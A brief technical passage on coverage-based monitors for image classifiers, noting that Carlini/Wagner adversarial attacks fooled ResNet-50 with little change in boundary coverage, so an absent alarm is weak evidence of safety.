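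An alarm from such a monitor is a reason for caution, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Carlini/Wagner attacks fooled ResNet-50 while barely changing its boundary coverage, so a monitor using the same limits would probably miss many of those images.
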